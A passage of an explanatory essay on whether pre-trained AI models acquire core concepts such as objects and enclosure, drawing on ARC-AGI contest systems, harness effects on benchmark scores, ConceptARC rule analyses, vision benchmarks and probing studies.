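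Without test-time training, the scores of systems like Jack Cole's drop from 35% to 1% or 2%. The starting weights are the same in both cases, so the drop gives some indication of how much pre-training contributed. What the model had learned earlier was of little use until it had adjusted to the puzzle at hand. But the adjustment was small and the demonstrations few, so the starting weights must have been close to ones that work.

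### Whose priors are in a generated puzzle?

A few hundred public puzzles are not enough to fine-tune a language model well, so NVARC and its rivals relied on generated ones. For example, a team might have a language model write two short programs. One draws random green outlines, some with notches open to the outside, and the other colours every enclosed cell yellow. Running the two together produces as many examples as the team needs. To imitate ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the team could combine this rule with another, so that the colour inside each outline depends on the number of holes in a nearby shape.

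A network trained on these examples learns its prior about enclosure from data, and nothing in its architecture encodes inside or outside. In that sense, generated puzzles support Sutton's argument against writing such notions into the program.

They are much weaker evidence that a machine could pick up the notion from ordinary experience. Someone chose to include ten thousand examples of enclosure and none of a rule such as "turn the grid blue if it has a prime number of green cells". That choice supplies a good part of what is on Chollet's list. When a language model writes the generators, it makes some of the choices, but it learned what a sensible puzzle looks like from text and code that people wrote, perhaps including Hodel's published programs for the ARC training puzzles, so the solver still receives human priors indirectly.

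To separate these sources, a team could remove every generated puzzle about enclosure, train the solver on the rest, and test it on enclosure puzzles. If its score held up, the concept must have come from the original pre-training or from something more general in the other puzzles. A sharp fall in the score would mean that the generators had supplied the concept. Teams in a contest have little reason to run this test, since removing useful puzzles can only lower their ranking.

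Two entries in the 2025 contest relied less on human knowledge of the puzzles. SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, has a language model write programs, improves them through evolutionary search, and then fine-tunes the model on records of its searches. According to ARC Prize, it reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made DSL or a collection of human solutions. Pang's entry writes programs in Python, a general-purpose language, and builds its own library of operations as it goes. It selects which operations to keep, whereas the icecuber library of 2020 needed an author who understood the puzzles. Both systems still start from a language model trained on a great deal of human code.

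### From o3 to the 2026 models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards steps that lead to correct answers. OpenAI's o3 was the first to do well on ARC. In December 2024 it scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test set as 100 unpublished puzzles.

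OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, which the rules allowed. o3's improvement over GPT-4o's 5% therefore had at least three possible causes: practice on ARC, reinforcement learning, and far more computation per puzzle.

Scores dropped on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's comparison of models from June 2025, Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6%, the best of the reasoning models, and o3 scored 6.5%. Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, two large models that answered without long reasoning, scored zero. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, so the top score had risen by more than 80 points in about thirteen months.

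By November the leading models had little room left to improve on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2, where the average member of the human panel scored 60%. Ten models are tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Pre-training alone still does not guarantee a high score. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on the same list, scored 22.7% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026. CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights and no pre-training, scored about 20% and 4%, though on the public puzzles of the two benchmarks.

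### What the 2026 contest systems were built on

Companies have not published what their leading models trained on, so the ARC Prize contest is a better source of evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target score of 85% on the private puzzles, within fixed limits on computing. Competing systems run without internet access, so they can't send a puzzle to a commercial model.

Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Faisal. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. The research company Tufa Labs came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time but does not name the model behind Chen's system.

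Frieder describes in detail one top-ranked system, which scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It is built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model with 176 billion weights, 44 times as many as the model NVARC used a year earlier. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 352 gigabytes, far more than the contest's graphics cards can hold, so the team removed some of its parts and stored many of the others in three bits per weight.

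For an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the system starts several copies of the model as independent agents, each in its own workspace. Each agent writes a program meant to turn the input grids into the output grids, runs it, and revises it if the result is wrong. Another agent, called the refiner, then inspects their solutions and corrects the candidate answers. Case and Danger count 240 puzzles in a contest run, so the system's twelve hours allow an average of three minutes per puzzle.

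In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected rules and reusable scripts. Unlike NVARC, which adjusted its model's weights to learn each puzzle, this system keeps its weights fixed on the test games and uses these files to learn.

The team also used reinforcement learning, training further on recordings of its agents' attempts in the same software they would use in the contest. One chosen submission in each contest ran on the resulting weights, which replaced the earlier ones after six hours on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score. A smaller model from the same family, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's own tests, so the system built around the base model may account for a good part of the 87.22%, but the difference in model size makes the comparison rough.

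None of the components Frieder lists is a library of ARC operations like icecuber's. The Duck, the system with which Tufa Labs won an interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 in June, used a Qwen model with 27 billion weights that played each game by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that the model did worse with hand-made tools and better when it improvised. Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better base models and to giving the model pictures as well as text.

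The other two prize-winners offer some support. Murad's third-place entry could generate several possible actions and choose between them, but its best run had all the code for this switched off. The second-place entry, Reki, kept one hand-made prior, a rule that makes exploratory clicks more likely to target small, button-like shapes in rare colours. Reki's team made such features easy to switch off, which let the team measure the effect of each one.

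This is what Sutton would predict, and it reverses the pattern of 2020, when hand-made operations were the best method available. The evidence is thin, though, because ARC Prize's account does not report The Duck's scores both with and without the tools, and the June system may differ from the one that won in December. The Duck also kept a segmentation tool, which helps modestly with objectness by dividing the screen into regions for the model to examine more closely. Hand-made knowledge had still helped a weaker model, since AlexNot's Core Knowledge pattern-matchers raised NVARC's contest score by several points.

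### One set of weights, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest evidence that a score can change while a model's priors stay the same. A harness, the software that connects a model to a test, determines what the model sees, what it can remember between moves and whether it can run code.

The games have their own measure, which compares the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the median number among people who completed that level. To score 100%, a system must finish every level of every game in no more actions than this human baseline. Because the baseline leaves out people who did not finish the level, an ordinary player scores far below 100%. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average person scored 48% on the public games.

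When the games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.51%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could barely play simple two-dimensional games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of the problem to the harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with a summary,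 the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games in two setups. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. When both runs used the model's highest reasoning setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

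With the adapter, the amount of reasoning also made little difference to scores. Across six settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The lowest adapter score came from the setting with no extended reasoning, but it was still more than 60 points above the standard harness. Keeping a usable history of the game may therefore matter as much as keeping the reasoning.

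Other models show a similar gap:

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. ARC Prize's results list includes only their higher scores, without the harness used. For Gemini and GPT-6.2, these match the adapter scores that Faisal reports. Claude's higher score is inferred to be an adapter score too. The harness also changes the ranking, with Claude Fable 5.2 leading on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leading with the adapter.

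Which harness is fairer depends on what one wants to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for announcing a new era based on the 99.9% result. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all users and weren't developed for the test, but he sees a parity problem when companies use different settings. People playing the games remember what they were just thinking, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human trials.

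GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so any notion of an object it had when it scored 99.9% was also present when it scored 62.7%. A low score on these games is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks Core Knowledge. The near-zero scores of March 2026 may partly reflect models repeatedly losing track of where they were in a game.

More elaborate harnesses have produced similar results. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness that makes a model work in two stages. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. This score is slightly inflated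 because the researchers reran games with poor results at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

Schema's designers built in the idea that a scene consists of objects with properties, which is close to what Marcus and Spelke would want a learner to start with. But they instructed the model to work out for itself what the objects are in each game, which it could not have done without a usable notion of an object. Similarly, Aw and colleagues built a procedure into their network but left it to learn the content from children's video.

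NVIDIA (2026) reached 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and AVO, a system it had first used to speed up software for graphics processors. For the games, NVIDIA changed only the tools that connect AVO to its task and the way it evaluates results. AVO adds persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, neither of which concerns objects or space. NVIDIA compares its result with a 30% baseline, but that appears to be ARC Prize's official score on unpublished games. Models tend to do better on the public games, so part of the 70-point difference may come from the games being easier.

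### Other explanations for the scores

Perhaps the models succeed because they have seen so much of ARC. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed Gemini using ARC's colour names for bare digits, and concluded that models were overfitting to the first two generations of the benchmark. It could not tell whether companies had trained on ARC material deliberately, or how much the training helped. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but the model can still benefit if those puzzles closely resemble thousands it has practised on.

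The contrast between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores fits this suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol's family scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. In November the smaller model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55%, respectively. ARC Prize restricts both tests to Core Knowledge, so a lack of those priors can't easily explain such a gap. Familiarity with the older format could explain it, since public puzzles of that kind had been available for years. Another possible cause is difficulty in exploring and remembering over many moves, which the harness experiments show accounts for part of the gap.

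Exposure to ARC material matters more for Chollet's measure of intelligence than for the dispute over data. A model that learned about enclosure from a million ARC-like puzzles has learned a prior, but its score is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar problems, and no evidence of whether ordinary text or pictures would have taught it the same thing.

Reinforcement learning also makes it hard to tell how much pre-training contributes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model's abilities to pre-training, reinforcement learning and work on alignment, without separating their effects. Rewarding a model for correct answers might teach it to check its work and abandon bad guesses, in which case it already had the priors. It might also teach the priors themselves, if the tasks include puzzles or games. This uncertainty weakens the claim that pre-training supplies the priors, but not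 the broader claim that a machine can learn what it needs, because in either case the model learned from data before the test.

Code tools are another source of priors. SciPy, a widely used Python library, includes a function that fills the holes in a shape. An agent that calls it can solve the puzzle of the green outline without tracing the boundary itself, as long as it recognizes that the puzzle is about holes. The agent then relies on a prior that a programmer built in, even though nobody gave it a library made for ARC. Models also write such tools themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a solver for a maze game, extended it to handle combat and moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. But the model did not need code to succeed, since it also succeeded with the provider adapter, which gave it no place to run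 code.

Without code, Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, that it is carrying nothing, and its direction. The notes also list objects, rules and unfinished plans. They suggest that Astra represented the games in terms similar to those of Core Knowledge, though a useful notation could also be based on shallower regularities.

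Another possibility is that the systems simply try more answers. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% by having it repeatedly check and revise its work. The cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. This kind of search can turn a weak preference for the right kind of rule into a correct answer, but some prior has to supply that preference. If a model proposes the right program once in 50 attempts, 100 attempts will include it about 87% of the time, and checking them against the demonstrations can often identify it. If the model proposes it once in a million attempts, 100 attempts will find it in only about one puzzle in 10,000.

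These explanations overlap, and researchers cannot separate them using a final score alone. Four systems would get the same mark for colouring the same five cells inside the green outline, even if the first learned about enclosure from pictures and text, the second practised on ten thousand generated outlines, the third called a function that fills holes, and the fourth tried several hundred programs until one fitted. To measure what pre-training contributes, researchers would have to train two versions of a model, removing ARC-like material from the pre-training of only one, and test both with the same harness and computing budget, but most cannot afford to train a leading model twice.

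## Tests of which concepts pre-trained models use

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure. A pupil can perform well by memorizing answers without understanding the subject, or understand it and still lose marks by miscopying a digit. Puzzle scores measure only performance, so to learn which concepts pre-trained models use, researchers have asked models to explain their answers, altered tests so that shortcuts fail, and examined their internal activity.

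### Puzzles grouped by concept

In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles sorted by concept. It covers 16 concepts, including inside and outside, same and different, counting, and cleaning up noise. Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, or 480 test grids in total. The puzzles are deliberately simple, and the ten for each concept use it in different ways. For example, one puzzle might require recolouring whatever is inside a shape, and another deleting it. A solver that gets only a few of the ten right probably lacks the general concept.

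Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared people with three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one try at each grid and had to give both the output grid and a rule, in words, that explained the demonstrations. The researchers presented the puzzles either as rows of digits or as images, and tested the models with and without the ability to run Python code. The human answers and rules came from the 2023 study, whose online participants saw images.

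| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| People | – | – | 73% | – |

The models' scores are for medium reasoning effort. At low effort, o3 scored 68% when given text and no access to Python. When given images, o3 benefited from extra effort only if it could also run code, which it used to analyse the picture.

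### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues then read the rules and sorted them into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits every demonstration but relies on something else, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. The next table shows the rules that accompanied correct answers. The models' figures are for text puzzles with Python.

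| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People (images) | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

In one puzzle, the output is a single cell with the colour found in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often, sort their code numbers and return the second smallest. This produced the right cell, but the rule is wrong. In a row of green (3), grey (5) and cyan (8), each colour appears once, and the second smallest code is that of grey, the middle cell. If green and grey swap places, the middle cell is green, but the rule still returns grey.

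Unintended rules also produce many wrong answers. In 52% of the text puzzles o3 got wrong, its rule fitted all the demonstrations but was not the intended one. These errors are direct evidence about the model's priors, because the demonstrations could not determine which rule was intended.

About 7% of people's correct answers also came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 27% of o3's. But the researchers could not classify 19% of the human rules. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and excluding the unclear rules gives 9%, but the true difference could be smaller than the first two figures suggest. The people also saw colours, while the models saw digits. People shown digits might also notice that a number is the second smallest, but nobody has tested this.

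Some of the classifications are debatable. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini decided which magenta cells to remove by checking whether they touched black cells connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as an unintended rule because it relies on neighbouring cells rather than containment. Yet "connected to the edge" is a reasonable definition of "outside", and the same method finds the five enclosed cells in the puzzle with the green outline. Gemini's rule seems close to the intended concept, though few people would describe it that way.

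A model might also state a rule other than the one it used to reach its answer. The researchers checked for this and found that the output grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of cases, so the rules are useful evidence. However, they may not reflect a consistent way of thinking. When each model attempted 48 of the test grids three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of the grids.

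Unintended rules were most common where the puzzle depended on objectness. On average, they made up 30% of the text rules that fitted the demonstrations, but they made up 71% for puzzles about which shape lies on top of another and 52% for puzzles about removing noise. In one of the overlap puzzles, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one filling the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This rule often works because a covered shape loses cells, but it doesn't require the idea that the shape continues underneath.

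On the clean-up puzzles, o3 solved 47% of the text grids and people solved 89%. On the counting puzzles, o3 solved 80% and people solved 61%. Output size may also contribute to this difference, since a counting puzzle often has a tiny output while a clean-up puzzle requires the solver to reproduce most of the grid.

For 95% of the test grids, the intended rule appeared in the output of at least one of the three models in at least one of the text conditions, so the models did not usually lack the idea altogether. They seem to lack the human tendency to favour that rule over others that fit. A prior can mean having a concept available or favouring it when the evidence is ambiguous, and training appears to have supplied the concepts more fully than the tendency to favour them.

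Beger and colleagues also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depended on the usual digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and changed nothing else. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits by training on ARC. Punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read as a grid, since such models sometimes treat several marks as one unit. GPT-5.2 still kept about five-sixths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

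### The same puzzles as images

The collapse in accuracy on images is weaker evidence that the models lacked the concepts than it appears, because they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right output. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the grids and produced the right output for only 29%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and got 5.8% right. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, placed a shape slightly off or confused two colours. Such mistakes appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. On text, by contrast, accuracy had overstated how often the models found the intended rule.

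The puzzles about inside and outside show the same thing for a single concept. With Python, o3 solved 80% of them when they were presented as text and 17% when they were presented as images. A model without a concept of enclosure should have failed at both.

However, a model that fails to see something may also lack part of the concept. If Scholl is right that infants' knowledge of objects belongs to vision, a model that can't tell which patches of an image belong to the same object is missing part of the prior, even if it reasons well about objects in text. On that view, the 2025 models could use their concept of an object in words and digits, but only unreliably in pictures.

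### A larger set of puzzles

Recent models may have trained on ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program, described in *ConceptARC at Scale*, that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle combines a layout of shapes, a selector that picks out some of them and an action that changes the selected shapes. For example, a layout might contain a hollow yellow rectangle and scattered red cells. Selecting the cells inside the rectangle and turning them green makes a puzzle about inside and outside. Selecting what is above a certain shape instead makes a puzzle about above and below.

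The study, published in November 2026, tests eight open language models on 1,600 puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The models read the grids as text. The researchers made the puzzles and checked them by hand, and an independent annotator identified the intended concept for 97% of them.

The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It scored 83% on finding a centre, 58% on inside and outside, 40% on order, 36% on same and different, and 33% on counting. Counting was one of o3's strengths on the original puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the new counting puzzles are harder because the solver must draw the count as coloured bars or stripes over the input grid. A low counting score may therefore be weak evidence that a model cannot count.

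Testing each puzzle on ten grids shows how consistently a model applies a rule. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If the model either had a puzzle's rule or didn't, the two figures would be much closer. Mistakes in applying the right rule could explain some of the gap, since a model that has the rule and fills in each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 35% of puzzles. But mistakes at that rate can't explain the whole gap, so the model probably often had a rule that worked for some grids and not others.

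The researchers also trained VARC, the small network that treats grids as images, from random weights on the demonstrations for all 1,600 puzzles. They gave it no further training at test time. It solved 18% of the test grids overall and 39% of those about inside and outside. GPT-OSS-120B, a language model with thousands of times as many weights, solved 34% of the inside and outside grids. For this concept, a format that shows which cells are neighbours helped more than pre-training on a large amount of text.

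When VARC had 24 demonstrations per puzzle instead of three, its score rose to 77%, higher than any language model's. The language models still had only three demonstrations, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much pre-training helped them. It let the best one reach most of VARC's score with an eighth of the demonstrations.

### Objects and other minds

ConceptARC's puzzles are grids, so they can't test what a model expects when an object goes out of sight. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* with CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos. The questions cover 12 abilities, which the researchers arranged by Piaget's stages of development. Several of these abilities, such as tool use, are not core systems in Spelke's theory. The study compares 230 models, none more recent than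 early 2025.

| Solver | Object boundaries | Continuity | Permanence | Seeing what others see | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.7% | 78.9% | 88.1% | 92.0% | 91.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 78.8% | 64.0% | 57.0% | 55.2% | 98.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 63.4% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6% | 69.2% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 98.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 81.2% | 61.3% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 91.6% |

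These models judged where one object ends and another begins about as well as people, and they matched or beat people on tool use. They did much worse on questions about hidden objects and about what another person can see. Children master these abilities in roughly the opposite order.

The permanence scores are hard to interpret because some questions also require the model to track objects as they move. In one kind of question, a video shows a ball going under one of several cups, the cups then change places, and the model must say where the ball is. A model could expect the ball to still exist but lose track of which cup it is under, and an infant who passes the drawbridge test might well fail this question too.

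To look for shortcuts, Li and colleagues paired 45 of their questions with altered versions that have the same wording but the opposite correct answer. One original question involves a bridge that appears to narrow as it recedes, although its real width doesn't change. An altered picture could show a bridge that actually narrows. A model that has learned to answer "the width is constant" for every bridge would get the first question right and the second wrong.

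Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on the two. Some, including GPT-4o, answered the originals well and did worse than chance on the altered versions, as expected of a model that relies on familiar patterns. Others did the reverse, which Li and colleagues interpret as a lack of the concept. An answer that is wrong for the original picture can be right by accident when the correct answer is reversed. With only 45 pairs, the test can show a general tendency but little about any single concept.

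For seven of nine early abilities, scores rose significantly less with model size than for later ones, and scores for seeing what others see fell. This fits the view that more of the same training will not produce core concepts. However, most of these models had learned from similar collections of images and text, so comparing them by size does not show what different experience would do. On the altered pairs, the researchers found no simple relation between size and the use of shortcuts, so their broader conclusion that larger models rely on shortcuts instead of gaining understanding has weaker support.

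Li and colleagues found that adding a brief explanation of the relevant concept to the question raised accuracy by more than 6%. None of the other prompts they tried, such as asking the model to think step by step, helped as much. They suggest that the explanation helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has. If so, models have some of the concepts they appear to lack but fail to apply them unprompted. Similarly, o3 could often state an intended rule but did not always choose it.

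### Regular shapes

People and baboons performed differently on the test with four-sided shapes, and so have different kinds of neural network. In *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave the test to three networks trained on images. ResNet-50 had learned to label 1.2 million pictures, DINOv2 had trained on 142 million unlabeled pictures, and CLIP had trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures.

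Each network represents a picture as a long list of numbers. For each set of six shapes, the researchers counted the shape whose list was farthest from the other five as the network's choice, so the network did not have to answer a question. They did this for about 60,000 sets, using the same images that people and baboons had seen.

DINOv2 and CLIP made fewer errors when the shapes were regular, as people do, and their errors matched the human pattern most closely. ResNet-50 was closer to the baboons and showed no significant effect of regularity. None of these networks has built-in symbols for parallel lines or right angles, so a network can acquire an advantage with regular shapes without them. DINOv2 and CLIP differ from ResNet-50 in design, training method and amount of data, so the study can't show which difference was responsible.

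Other work has produced the same preference for regular shapes without relying on large amounts of data. *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity* (2024) started from CorNet, a network that resembled the baboons, and trained it further to represent two items as similar if the same process had probably produced them. This training produced the preference, while ordinary training with labels left the network the most baboon-like. In *Relational Constraints On Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023), the preference came from constraints on how a network handles relations. This prior can therefore come from the training goal or the structure of the network, as well as from large amounts of data.

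A preference for squares is only a small part of geometry. Campbell and colleagues also gave the networks a few example figures, built from lines and circles by the same rules, and tested whether they could identify new figures that followed those rules. CLIP was right 70% of the time, DINOv2 66% and ResNet-50 64%. The larger networks had only a small advantage on this task.

### Connectedness, enclosure and basic vision

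Whether a shape is connected, has a hole or lies inside a boundary can't be determined from one corner of a picture, because it depends on the whole figure. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tested models on such properties using maze-like images. Each image belonged to one of three topological classes, and the question was always the same, with the same five possible answers, two of which were never correct. Guessing among all five would score 20%, and always choosing the same one of the other three would score 33%.

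At the easiest level, with images only 29 squares wide, the seven models scored between 12% (o3) and 33% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each model gave much the same mix of answers for every class of image, so the images had almost no influence on its choices. Within each company's models, the ones with stronger reasoning did slightly worse.

This doesn't show that the models lacked the concepts. The o3 model, which scored 12% here, solved 80% of the ConceptARC text puzzles about inside and outside. Zhou and colleagues blame the part of the model that converts a picture into a form the language model can use, because it may discard the picture's overall structure. Their paper also gives no human scores for these images, and people might need to trace some of them with a finger.

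*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of basic visual skills. Its 388 questions involve matching shapes, following lines, imagining solid objects and completing patterns, with as little language as possible. Adults answered 94% correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored 50%, about 20 points below six-year-olds in a pilot study. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, GPT-5.2 scored 34% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14%. A month earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had been the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, so a model could lead on those puzzles despite very poor basic vision.

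The results also vary between similar tasks. Gemini scored 83% on a task that involves tracing lines through crossings but 13% on one that involves connecting lines. A model that lacked the idea of a continuous line should have done badly on both. Chen and colleagues suspected that the models struggled partly because they had to put visual answers into words, so they also asked image generators to draw the answers. The generators did better on some tasks where the other models did poorly, especially tracking, but were still unreliable.

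*KidVis* (2026) reports a similar gap between GPT-5, which scored 67, and children aged 6 and 7, who scored 95. Across 20 models, larger ones did not consistently score higher.

All these scores come from models of early 2026 or earlier, and such gaps can narrow quickly, as language models' progress on the IntPhys 2 videos shows. The studies of basic vision show that a model could acquire a great deal of knowledge and reasoning ability before it could reliably follow a line. They did not include GPT-6 or the other leading models of late 2026, which may or may not have the same weaknesses.

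### Activity inside the models

A model's answers and stated rules may each be misleading, so researchers can also examine the numbers it computes internally, a method called probing. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the activity in Qwen3.5-27B after it had read all three demonstrations of a puzzle but before it had written anything. They averaged the results over eight sets of demonstrations of the same rule to reduce the influence of particular grids.

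The next test measured which puzzles the model represented alike. If the model groups puzzles by action, its activity for one recolouring puzzle should be closer to its activity for another recolouring puzzle than to its activity for a puzzle that requires moving something. By chance, this would happen half the time.

Puzzles with similar layouts were closest together in the network's early layers, but the action mattered most in later layers. At the peak, puzzles with the same action were closer 73% of the time, compared with 64.5% for puzzles with the same ConceptARC concept and 58% for those with the same selector. Among puzzles that looked alike, the figure for actions was still 72%. VARC's learned codes for the puzzles were grouped by action even more strongly, at 86%.

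The model thus seems to represent something general about recolouring or moving, across puzzles with quite different rules. The evidence is weaker for notions such as inside and above, which mostly determine what the selector picks. A model could still represent these notions even if the puzzles that share them group weakly. For example, it could record whether one shape lies inside another in a small part of its activity, with little effect on how close two puzzles are overall.

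A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Campbell and colleagues measured a figure's complexity by the length of the program needed to draw it, then tried to predict that complexity from the list of numbers each network produced for the figure. A simple formula explained 59% of the variation for ResNet-50 and 65% for DINOv2. The two networks held nearly the same amount of information about complexity, but only DINOv2 showed the human preference for regular shapes.

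To show that a model uses a concept that a probe finds in its activity, researchers have to alter that activity and see how the model's output changes. For instance, they could shift Qwen3.5-27B's activity on a recolouring puzzle towards the activity typical of puzzles that involve moving shapes. If the model then moved the shapes instead of recolouring them, its grouping of puzzles by action would be part of how it solves them. Mondorf and colleagues propose this experiment but have not carried it out.
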